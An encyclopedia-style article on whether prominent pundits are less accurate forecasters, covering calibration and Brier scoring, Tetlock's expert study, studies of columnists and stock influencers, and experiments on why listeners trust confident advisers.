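# Public prominence of pundits and the rewards for confident, extreme predictions

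## What makes a forecast confident, extreme or accurate

A pundit is a person who gives opinions and predictions to the public, through the media or to a large online following. Pundits forecast elections, wars, recessions, share prices and, in recent years, the effects of artificial intelligence on the world. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have compared their predictions with those of less visible experts. Pundits tend to sound more confident, and several studies, the best known by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, find them less accurate. Other researchers have looked for reasons. Listeners may take confidence as a sign of knowledge, editors may prefer guests who speak without qualification, and forecasters may publicly predict something other than what they believe.

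Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from a few words that ordinary speech uses loosely. "Extreme" is the worst of them.

### Three senses of "extreme"

A forecast can be extreme because its probability is near 0% or 100%, or because it lies far from the consensus forecast, meaning the average or median of others' forecasts for the same quantity. People also call a forecast extreme when it concerns a dramatic outcome such as a war, a crash or a plague.

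A forecast can be nearly certain, far from the consensus or dramatic in its subject without being all three. "There is a 99% chance that the governing party holds this safe seat" is nearly certain, but other forecasters agree and the outcome is dull. An economist who expects 6% inflation when the median of her colleagues is 2% is far from the consensus, but she has not stated a probability and may have a good deal of doubt. A forecast of a one-in-a-million chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth this year has a dramatic subject and a probability very near 0%, but every astronomer might agree with it.

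Now take somebody who tells an interviewer that there is a 20% chance of AI causing human extinction. Public figures do say things close to this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put a "twenty percent probability" on AI turning out catastrophic. The outcome is about as dramatic as an outcome can be. The probability, though, is nowhere near 0% or 100%. Whoever states it thinks survival four times as likely as extinction. For comparison, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures that really are extreme in the sense of near-certainty: 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and less than 0.01% from Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher. (The list is second-hand, and the people on it do not all mean the same thing by "doom".)

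Judging whether 20% is far from the consensus takes more care. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of an expert panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Both medians are well below 20%, even though that event is broader than extinction. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the main AI venues about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer in its December 2024 round was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The speaker's 20% is twice that median, for a narrower event.

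A forecast of 20% looks less extreme against the mean, which was 18.3% in the same round because a minority gave very high numbers. Portfolio reports that 26% of the researchers gave 25% or more, so a person at 20% is above the typical researcher, but many others gave similar or higher numbers. Whether a forecast is extreme also depends on the group it is compared with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, where the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band and a speaker at 20% would have been one of the optimists.

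A forecast of a "20% chance of extinction" is extreme in its subject and relative to the median expert, but moderate as a probability. If an experiment finds that listeners trust a speaker who says "95%" over one who says "70%", that is evidence about how they respond to near-certainty. It gives no direct reason to think that the same listeners would reward a pundit for predicting a 20% chance of extinction, though they might for other reasons, such as the drama of the prediction.

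"Confident" is also a loose term. A person can state a middling probability very firmly, and most pundits state no probability. They say something "will" or "can't" happen and leave the audience to infer how likely it is. A numerical forecast is confident if it is near 0% or 100%. When forecasters give only words, a researcher has to convert the words into probabilities or rate the tone, and either step adds error.

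### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome almost never refutes a probability. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been right. Judging accuracy takes many forecasts, and there are two standard ways to do it.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which the stated probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify. A forecaster can be overconfident at some points of the scale and not confident enough at others. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, illustrates this with a small table of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast probability was between 80% and 100%, it rained half the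 time, so these forecasts were overconfident. When the probability was between 20% and 39%, it rained a tenth of the time, so these forecasts were not confident enough and should have been nearer zero.

Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it while telling people almost nothing. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock therefore also scored his experts on discrimination, which is high when a forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Statisticians use a related term, sharpness, for how concentrated the forecasts are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration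 also depends on what happens. Anyone can be sharp just by calling every outcome certain or impossible. The aim, in their account, is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability $q_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all $n$ forecasts:

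$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfection, and 1 is the score of someone who was certain every time and wrong every time.

Suppose there are ten events, of which seven happen, and each forecaster gives the same probability to all ten. A forecaster who says 70% has a gap of 0.3 on each of the seven events that happen, for a penalty of 0.09, and a gap of 0.7 on each of the other three, for a penalty of 0.49. The average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The same sum for other forecasters gives:

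| Probability stated each time | Penalty when the event happens | Penalty when it does not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

When forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecaster who says 95% each time and is right seven times out of ten scores worse than one who says 50% each time and so claims to know nothing. Saying 90% each time would score the same as saying 50%. Because errors are squared, moving from 70% to 95% reduces the penalty by less than 0.09 on each hit but increases it by more than 0.41 on each miss, so three misses outweigh seven hits.

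A viewer who only counts right and wrong calls would see no difference between the 70% forecaster and the 95% forecaster, because both expected all ten events and were right about seven. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with an event whose true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% are equally accurate if accuracy means picking the more likely side, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

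High confidence is not a fault in itself. If a forecaster could say 95% for the seven events that happen and 5% for the three that do not, her score would be 0.0025, far better than anything in the table. Brier gives an example in which actual forecasts went part of the way, using ten forecasts of rain from a stretch where it rained three times. On the scale that most people use now, saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and the actual forecasts, which varied from case to case, scored about 0.095. (Brier's own figures are 0.42 and 0.19, because he added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which gives a scale from 0 to 2.) He remarks that the most useful forecasts are generally those in the extreme classes. A very good forecaster would therefore often make near-certain forecasts, but a bad one can easily make them too, and readers can't tell the two apart without a record of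 outcomes.

According to Gneiting and Raftery, such scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, since otherwise differences in skill are mixed with differences in how predictable the questions were. A pundit who predicts that incumbents will win safe seats will have a better Brier score than one who predicts the dates of coups, even though the second may be the better forecaster. Yang and colleagues note that timing has the same effect, because an event may be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before. Pundits choose their own topics and when to speak, so this problem affects nearly every attempt to rate them from their public statements.

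### Belief and stated forecast

If forecasters know they will be scored, the scoring rule affects what they say. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried about this. He wrote that under some of the verification schemes then in use, a forecaster could score better by "playing the system" than by saying what he thought would happen.

His score removes the temptation. Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster holds in private, her belief, and $q$ the one she gives to others, her stated forecast. By her own lights the event happens with probability $p$, so the penalty she expects is

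$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on what she says. The second is the squared distance between statement and belief, and it is zero only when $q = p$. If she believes 70% and says 70%, she expects a score of 0.21; if she believes 70% and says 95%, she expects 0.2725. Stating any probability other than the one she believes worsens her expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Brier says that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

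Scoring rules that look reasonable can fail to reward honest forecasts. Suppose the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that gap. A forecaster who believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best by claiming certainty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a weather forecaster whose payment rule similarly gives her "an incentive to lie".

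Even a strictly proper scoring rule works only if the forecaster has no other stake in the outcome. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes this as perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying people for their beliefs, because the reward must be worth the same to them whichever outcome occurs. Extinction is the extreme case, since a forecaster who can collect only if humanity survives gets the largest payment by stating a 0% chance of extinction, whatever she believes.

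Television appearances have no equivalent of the Brier score. The guest seldom gives a number or a date, and usually nobody writes the prediction down. The rewards (another invitation, new followers, book sales) mostly come before the outcome, from people reacting to how the guest came across. Her stated forecast can therefore differ from her belief. She might exaggerate, which here means stating a forecast further from the consensus than her belief, or herd, which means stating one closer to it. Economists have modelled when each would benefit the forecaster. More generally, she may be signalling, which means choosing what to say partly for what it tells the audience about her. She also misstates her belief if she leaves out her doubt. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency".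 By consistency he meant agreement between what forecasters think and what they issue.

A track record cannot show whether a forecaster is misleading her audience or is honestly mistaken. In the ten-event example, someone who sincerely believes the probability is 95% scores 0.2725, the same as someone who believes it is 70% but says 95% for effect. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as the same person's forecasts in private and in public, or before and after a change in what she stands to gain. A finding that pundits are overconfident on the air therefore does not show whether they are also overconfident in private.

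### Measuring prominence, and the question

Prominence is how much public attention a forecaster gets. Researchers measure it by counting media mentions, programme appearances or social network followers. These counts are easy to make but somewhat crude, because a newspaper mention may be a quotation or a rebuttal, and follower numbers are a poor measure for someone whose audience watches television. Prominence also differs from professional standing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes Bengio as the most cited living scientist, but citations measure attention from other researchers rather than the public.

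A study of prominence and accuracy is more reliable if it measures prominence first and then scores the forecasts that follow. If a correct call makes a forecaster famous, measuring prominence afterwards will show a link between fame and accuracy even if the call was luck.

These terms divide the question into two. The first is whether prominent forecasters are less accurate than less prominent ones, on comparable questions and by a score that accounts for their stated confidence. The second is whether public attention rewards traits that make forecasters less accurate, such as unjustified certainty, distance from the consensus or a taste for dramatic outcomes. Answering yes to one does not settle the other. Prominent forecasters might do worse only because journalists ask them harder questions. Or attention might well favour overconfident people, some of whom know enough more than their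 rivals to offset their overconfidence.

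## How accurate prominent forecasters have been

In the mid-1980s, Philip Tetlock began collecting probability forecasts from specialists in politics and economics. He compared the forecasts with what happened and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Many claims that famous pundits forecast badly trace back to this book, and some of them go well beyond its findings.

### Tetlock's study

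*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, 2011) reports that the project had 284 participants, who gave 82,361 probabilities. A typical participant, Collins writes, had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. Each question had three possible answers. For example, a government could lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it, and GDP growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that. The expert divided ten points among the three answers, so a split of 7, 2 and 1 meant 70%, 20% and 10%. Each question therefore produced three probabilities, which is presumably why *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's 2011 account of the project, gives a total of only "some 28,000 predictions", since a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

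Tetlock compared the experts with two easy baselines. The first gave each answer a probability of one third, equivalent to the average result of a chimpanzee throwing darts. The second was a set of simple rules that predicted more of whatever had been happening. The average expert did slightly better than the first and slightly worse than the second. Formal statistical models did much better than the experts or either baseline. Geoffrey Colvin reports in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, a 2006 *Fortune* column, that the best experts could explain no more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, while crude algorithms could explain 25% to 30% and sophisticated ones 47%.

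Deep knowledge of a subject improved forecasts surprisingly little. Steve LeCompte, who reviewed Tetlock's book for an investment research site, reports that specialists did about as well as "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for sophisticated professionals working outside their specialism. Both groups did better than undergraduates.

The experts were also overconfident. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident something would happen, it did about 70% of the time.

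Tetlock's starkest figures are for ten-year forecasts of dramatic change. In a newspaper article about the project, he described "boomsters", who gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and "doomsters", who gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Always giving 70% to events that happen 12% of the time produces a Brier score of about 0.44, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Neither group's probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The doomsters went wrong by giving middling-to-high probabilities to dramatic events that seldom happen, such as the disintegration of Canada, Nigeria and Belgium, which had not occurred when Tetlock wrote.

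### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some experts were consistently better forecasters than others, and Tetlock found that what distinguished them was their style of thinking. Years of experience and access to classified information did not separate good forecasters from bad ones. Whether experts leaned left or right made little difference, although moderates did better than people at either end of the political spectrum.

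He took his labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog knows one big thing, such as libertarianism or Marxism, and stretches it to explain as much as possible. A fox knows many small things, distrusts grand theories and tolerates conflicting evidence. The labels mark the ends of a continuum, so the two groups overlap.

Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, so their advantage did not come from caution alone. Hedgehogs expected too much change. They did worst on long-term forecasts about their own specialism, where one might expect an expert to have the greatest advantage. Tetlock's explanation, in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, is that such an expert uses knowledge "very selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions".

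The two groups also responded differently to being wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, prescribes how much an expert should change her confidence in her view after an outcome, given the odds she stated beforehand. When events went against them, foxes made 59% of the prescribed change and hedgehogs 19%. When events went their way, hedgehogs made 80% of it and foxes 60%. An expert who updates much more after successes than after failures will become more confident over her career, whether or not she becomes more accurate.

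The economist John Cochrane is among those who have defended hedgehogs. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied that the book, or a 2010 symposium on it, had already considered each of his defences. One obvious defence is that hedgehogs make bold forecasts that often fail, but their successes are valuable enough to make up for the failures. Hedgehogs did use probabilities of 0% and 100% more often than foxes. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for correct forecasts at those extremes, but LeCompte reports that no reasonable amount closed the gap between the two groups. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions didn't close it either. Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes, since hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but they drew level only when the credit was implausibly generous.

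When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, they judged each future more likely, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. The limited evidence suggested that such exercises made their forecasts worse.

### Fame and overconfidence

The findings above concern thinking style. The book's finding on fame is narrower than its reputation suggests. LeCompte describes it as a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence. Menand's *New Yorker* review, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes the sentence that many later writers have paraphrased: experts "in demand" were "more overconfident than their colleagues" who received less public attention.

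In his newspaper article, Tetlock mentions Google hits as a measure of fame, and hedgehogs had more of them. Google opened in 1998, more than a decade after the first forecasts, so the hits must have been counted after many of the predictions were made. That leaves open whether overconfidence made these experts famous or fame made them overconfident. In a passage of the book that Stafforini reproduces in *Balance foxes and hedgehogs*, Tetlock writes that causality "surely flows in both directions", though both explanations he gives begin with overconfidence. Overconfident experts may be more quotable, and they may also be keener to be quoted.

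The same passage reports that experts who tended to argue in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). Both links are modest, since 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their squares imply that this style of argument is associated with about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in prominence.

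Balanced thinking, as Tetlock measured it, probably explains only part of the link he reports between fame and overconfidence, if that link is solid. If balanced thinking were the only thing connecting them, the correlation between fame and overconfidence in a simple linear model would be the product of these two figures, 0.37 × 0.28, or about 0.10. A correlation that small is hard to tell from chance among 284 people. A more precise measure of thinking style might explain more of the link.

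An overconfident forecaster can still be more accurate than a well-calibrated one. Suppose half the events on a list each have an 80% chance of happening and the other half a 20% chance. An expert who says 90% for the first half and 10% for the second is overconfident, and her expected Brier score is 0.17 (lower is better). A colleague who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. The expert does better because she can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

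Popular retellings tend to skip this step. Colvin's column, subheaded "More famous = less accurate", calls fame the "one consistent differentiator" among the experts, though that description fits thinking style much better. Gardner also writes in *Clear confident and wrong* that more famous experts are less accurate. The average expert in Tetlock's data did slightly better than chance, but the science writer Jonah Lehrer wrote that the pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time and that a chimpanzee would therefore have beaten the vast majority of them.

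Tetlock himself, and not only journalists, makes the stronger claim about fame when he speaks to a general audience. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the confident pundits the media flock to are on average "not nearly as good forecasters" as the boring ones. The reasoning is that famous experts tend to be hedgehogs, and hedgehogs forecast worse. That is plausible, but if the correlation between fame and style is near 0.28, many foxes will be well known and many hedgehogs obscure.

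Tetlock's data also offer some evidence on whether pundits believe what they say. His experts were overconfident even though they gave their probabilities to a researcher, not a public audience. Some hedgehogs defended themselves by saying that their aim was to influence events and please reporters, not to be accurate. According to LeCompte, that motive was unrelated both to accuracy and to whether an expert was a fox or a hedgehog.

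### Were the questions too hard?

Bryan Caplan, an economist who admires the book, thinks it is unfair to experts. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he points to a rule in the book's methodological appendix that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Experts will find a question dumb when they all agree on the answer, so the rule removed the questions on which they know most and left those they dispute. Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident about the disputed questions but denies that the study shows anything about their core findings.

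Two years later, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Caplan also argued that the questions were "too easy for chimps". A random guesser choosing among three sensible answers is right a third of the time. If the guesser had to come up with a figure for GDP growth unaided, most of its guesses would be absurd, and the experts would look brilliant by comparison. He also notes that in the one major comparison with laypeople, the Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts and worse than chance.

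The economist Robin Hanson commented under the first post that this was "a fine hypothesis" and that he hoped someone would test it. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins grants that Tetlock may have been harder on experts than they deserve, but he thinks simple extrapolation is a better standard than the chimpanzee, and the experts did worse than simple extrapolation. A forecaster who always predicted the most common outcome would also have done better than they did.

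Caplan's objection is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the book that experts know nothing. It does much less to weaken the comparisons between experts, because foxes and hedgehogs alike went without the easy questions. Television hosts also seldom ask their guests about matters on which every specialist agrees, so a test of disputed questions seems about right for judging pundits.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist, is surprised that anyone expected a different result. He argues that experts are people who know an unusual number of facts about a subject, and that their training does not teach them how to turn those facts into predictions. If he is right, an expert's well-earned reputation for knowledge is no special reason to believe their predictions.

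### Columnists and Sunday-morning guests

Tetlock chose the questions his forecasters answered, whereas Donaldson and colleagues, five students at Hamilton College in New York State, scored predictions that commentators had made unprompted. They drew names at random from a combined list of the 22 most widely read American newspaper columnists and the 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the three big Sunday-morning talk shows between September 2007 and December 2008, and ended up with 26 journalists and politicians. For most of them, the students went through 20 columns or up to 20 broadcasts and extracted every prediction they could check.

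Almost nobody on the list gave a probability, so the students rated the wording of each prediction from 1 ("will not happen") to 5 ("will happen"), with 3 for a hedge. Two students rated each person's predictions separately and then compared their ratings. For the final score, a prediction that leaned the right way earned a point, one that leaned the wrong way lost a point, and a hedge counted as zero. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, so scores could range from −10 to 10.

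The columnist and economist Paul Krugman came first with a score of 8.2, from 15 correct predictions, one wrong and one hedged. Another columnist, Cal Thomas, came last with −8.7, from one correct prediction and 14 wrong. Senator Lindsey Graham scored −3.4 on 41 predictions, many of which restated that his friend John McCain would win the presidency. He was still predicting this two days before the election, although polls clearly showed McCain behind.

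Six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the students could not tell whether the other 16 differed from chance. Their conclusion that such commentators are "no better than a coin flip" is stronger than their data can support. Several people had ten or fewer testable predictions, and failing to find a difference from chance in so few is not evidence that they did no better than chance.

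The test also penalises hedging, because it counts a hedge as a miss. Sam Donaldson, a television journalist, had seven predictions right, nine wrong and nine hedged. The students scored him as seven right out of 25 and found him significantly worse than a coin flip. On the 16 predictions where he took a side, a coin flip would do as badly or worse about 40% of the time. This rule favours the unqualified style that Tetlock found in his worst forecasters. The test also treats "will" and "probably will" alike, so the ranking cannot detect overconfidence.

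Commentators could also raise their scores with easy predictions. The columnist David Brooks got credit for predicting that the government would put oversight of the economy in place, and his colleague Maureen Dowd for predicting that many American troops would be in Iraq for a long time. The students found that liberals were more accurate than conservatives and that people with law degrees were less accurate than others. Liberals probably did better largely because the Democrats won the 2008 elections and partisans tend to predict that their own side will win. The students warn against generalising from this result.

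The Hamilton study offers little evidence on how prominence relates to accuracy, because everyone in it was prominent. The students did not include a group of obscure forecasters or test whether the best-known people in the sample did worse than the others. They did find that accuracy varied very widely among people who all appeared regularly in the national media, so a good record cannot explain how all of them won their columns and invitations.

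### Stock-market gurus and influencers

Market forecasts are easier to study because prices show whether most predictions were right, and anyone can look them up. CXO Advisory, the site for which LeCompte writes, graded the published stock-market forecasts of well-known gurus. In July 2011 it compared the accuracy of 60 of them with the number of Google results for each name alongside the words "stock market". The correlation was negative, so gurus who attracted more attention tended to have worse records. With only 60 people, chance will often produce a weak correlation in either direction, so the sign alone is weak evidence. The search counts also date from after the forecasts.

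In *Finfluencers*, a much larger study, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) looked at "finfluencers", people who give unsolicited investment advice on social media. They followed more than 29,000 users of StockTwits, a platform for messages about shares, from July 2013 to January 2017. Software rated each message as positive, negative or neutral about a share. The economists then calculated each user's abnormal return, which is what a person acting on the messages would have earned beyond what general market movements explain.

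With so many users, some will have excellent records by luck alone. To allow for this, Kakhbod and colleagues treat each record as true skill plus bell-shaped noise. They assume three kinds of user, whose true skill is positive, zero or negative, and look for the mixture that best reproduces the spread of records in the data:

| Type of user | Share of users | Monthly abnormal return from following the advice |
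|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | +2.6% |
| Unskilled | 16% | about zero |
| "Antiskilled" | 56% | −2.3% |

These shares are model estimates that depend on the model's assumptions. As a check, the economists split the period in half. Users with more estimated skill in the first half also had more in the second, but the relation was weak. Each additional 1% of estimated skill in the first half predicted only 0.09% more in the second. Trading against the antiskilled users would have earned an abnormal return of 1.2% a month in data that the economists had not used to classify them.

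Antiskilled users had the most followers and skilled users the fewest. Retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves, also tended to trade as the antiskilled users suggested and almost entirely ignored the skilled ones. Of these studies, this one gives the most direct evidence that more popular forecasters are less accurate, and its sample is about a hundred times the size of Tetlock's.

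Kakhbod and colleagues count anyone who posts as a finfluencer, so most of their subjects are not prominent by any ordinary standard. They also recorded follower counts when they downloaded the data, after the messages had been posted. If good advice attracted followers, this delay should have made popular users look better, but they look worse, so the timing does not explain the result. Popularity might itself lower the returns. When a user with a large following recommends a share, the followers may push its price up for a while, and anyone who buys at that price loses money when it falls back. Their statistical model allows messages, trades and prices to affect one another, which partly addresses this problem.

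The study does not measure confidence, since it classifies messages only as positive, negative or neutral, but it does cover forecasts far from the consensus. Skilled users tended to disagree with recent price movements, the news and the mood on the platform. Antiskilled users went along with the mood and praised shares that had just risen. On StockTwits, then, the users who departed from the consensus were the better forecasters, but they had smaller audiences. The economists suggest that investors prefer to follow people who behave as they do, and many investors chase rising prices.

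The result may not hold on other platforms. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Dim applied a similar method to Seeking Alpha, a site that publishes investors' articles, and found that 56% of its authors predicted returns correctly.

### Star analysts

In at least one profession, however, the better-known forecasters were more accurate. Stickel (1992) found that brokerage analysts in a published ranking of star analysts forecast company earnings better than their peers.

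Star analysts differ from television pundits in ways that could explain their accuracy. An earnings forecast gives a specific number for a specific date, and it can soon be checked against the figure the company publishes. The audience is largely professional investors, who lose money if they listen to the wrong analyst. A ranking based on their opinion will tend to reward accuracy, even if it also rewards good service and an agreeable manner. Stars may also have better access to company managers, in which case some of their accuracy results from their standing.

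Making scores available does not seem to be enough to draw attention to accurate forecasters. Share prices are public, and Kakhbod and colleagues argue that StockTwits users could identify skilled advisers from the way they post, yet the crowd follows less skilled ones. The website PunditTracker gave the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan a D for his predictions, but The New Yorker notes that Fox News and *The McLaughlin Group* went on featuring him. Analysts' clients lose money on a bad forecast, but a television producer doesn't, and he has little reason to look up a pundit's grade as long as viewers keep watching.

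## Why listeners trust confident advisers

Viewers who don't know a pundit's track record have to judge him by how he comes across. Psychologists have studied this in experiments, usually by having students or paid online volunteers judge fictional advisers. Listeners generally prefer the more confident adviser. How strongly they prefer him depends on whether they learn of his mistakes and on whether any doubt he expresses is about the event or about himself.

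### Two advisers who were right equally often

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the probability that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise. They always favoured the same direction, which was correct for 18 of the stocks. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The overconfident adviser's probabilities were 15 percentage points more extreme, so when the moderate adviser said 65%, the overconfident one said 80%.

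In a study by Price and Stone, two thirds of the students said they would rather hire an overconfident financial adviser than a less confident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more. In the last of three experiments, his confidence affected how many correct calls they thought he had made, although both advisers had made the same number. Price and Stone concluded that people use a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

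The students chose the forecaster with the worse Brier score. Suppose, to simplify, that the moderate adviser always gives 75% to the direction he favours and the overconfident adviser always gives 90%. The moderate adviser scores 0.19 and the overconfident adviser 0.21, where lower is better. The overconfident adviser's score is worse only because the Brier score penalises his six misses so heavily. A student who compares the two men stock by stock will see that he is closer to the truth on 18 of the 24 stocks.

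Keren and Teigen's *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* (2001) examines lay people's preference for definitive predictions. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun's *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), the two psychologists argued that an overconfident forecaster can look "more accurate, more often" to someone who examines each forecast separately. Keren and Teigen also suggested that people like probabilities near 0% or 100% because these separate likely events from unlikely ones more sharply. Someone deciding whether to buy a share gets clearer guidance from a 90% chance that it will rise than from a 70% chance.

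On this second account, listeners may prefer the surer adviser without believing that he knows more. Price and Stone accepted it as an alternative explanation of their result. The students did believe that the surer adviser knew more, which favours the confidence heuristic. They also overestimated how many of his calls were correct, but that fits either account, because a rise after a forecast of "80%" looks more like a correct call than a rise after "65%".

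### Why the heuristic is often reasonable

Honest people who know more can usually give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, so a listener who knows only what two honest people predict should trust the more confident one. For example, someone who walked past a shop an hour ago might say it is 95% likely to be open, while someone guessing from the day of the week might say 60%.

If two advisers are both calibrated, the more confident one is more accurate, so a listener can pick her out without seeing a track record. A calibrated adviser who says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and one who says 90% has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better.

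An adviser's confidence is sometimes a useful guide to their accuracy. In earlier experiments that Sah and colleagues review, advisers who reported more confidence were often more accurate, although the link was sometimes weak and some studies found none. In one set of experiments by Sniezek and Van Swol, advisers earned a reward when the people they advised were correct, and both sides knew this. The arrangement gave advisers good reason to report their confidence honestly and listeners good reason to believe them.

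Trusting the more confident adviser is a mistake when he is surer without being better informed. He may overrate his own knowledge, or he may exaggerate his confidence to impress people. When Tetlock's experts said 90%, they were right about 70% of the time. A listener who prefers one of them to a colleague who says 75% and is right 75% of the time has picked the less accurate adviser, and she could not have known that from the stated probabilities alone.

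### When listeners learn of a mistake

Listeners do trust confident people less when they see them make errors. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* with college students who read hypothetical testimony. In one of their two experiments, described in The Psychologist, a confident witness and an unconfident one gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. The students at first believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

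Both witnesses had made the mistake, which had nothing to do with the accident. The students seem to have treated it as evidence of how far they could trust each witness's confidence. In two follow-up experiments, also about car accidents, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They argue that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they get evidence about her calibration, and then judge her by whether her confidence was justified.

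These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, whose students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they could see the outcomes. Sah and colleagues designed two experiments to find out when each pattern holds. Participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to ten-pound intervals. They then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers told them the adviser had seen a full-body picture. More accurate answers earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

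In the first experiment, with 184 people, some participants had an adviser who was about 95% confident in each estimate and others had one who was about 30% confident. The adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, and participants learned the true weight each time. At the end they rated the adviser's credibility:

| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
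|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised an accurate adviser's rating and lowered an inaccurate one's. It made no detectable difference to how far participants followed the advice on five further photographs, which they judged without feedback. On these, they moved their estimates 84% of the way towards those of an adviser who had been right, and 54% of the way towards those of one who had been wrong five times in a row. They may have followed the inaccurate adviser that far because they thought he had seen a better picture.

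The second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied how easily participants could check the adviser's accuracy. One group learned after each photograph how close his estimate had been, another never learned, and a third could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect answer earned two tickets. The table gives the average distance that participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 100% means adopting it.

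| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The gap in the top row could easily be chance, and in that group the adviser's accuracy determined how far people followed him. When people had no information about his accuracy, it could not influence them, and his confidence mattered a great deal. Relying on his confidence was reasonable. If an adviser who has seen a better photograph says he is 95% sure, a listener with nothing else to go on should move most of the way towards his estimate.

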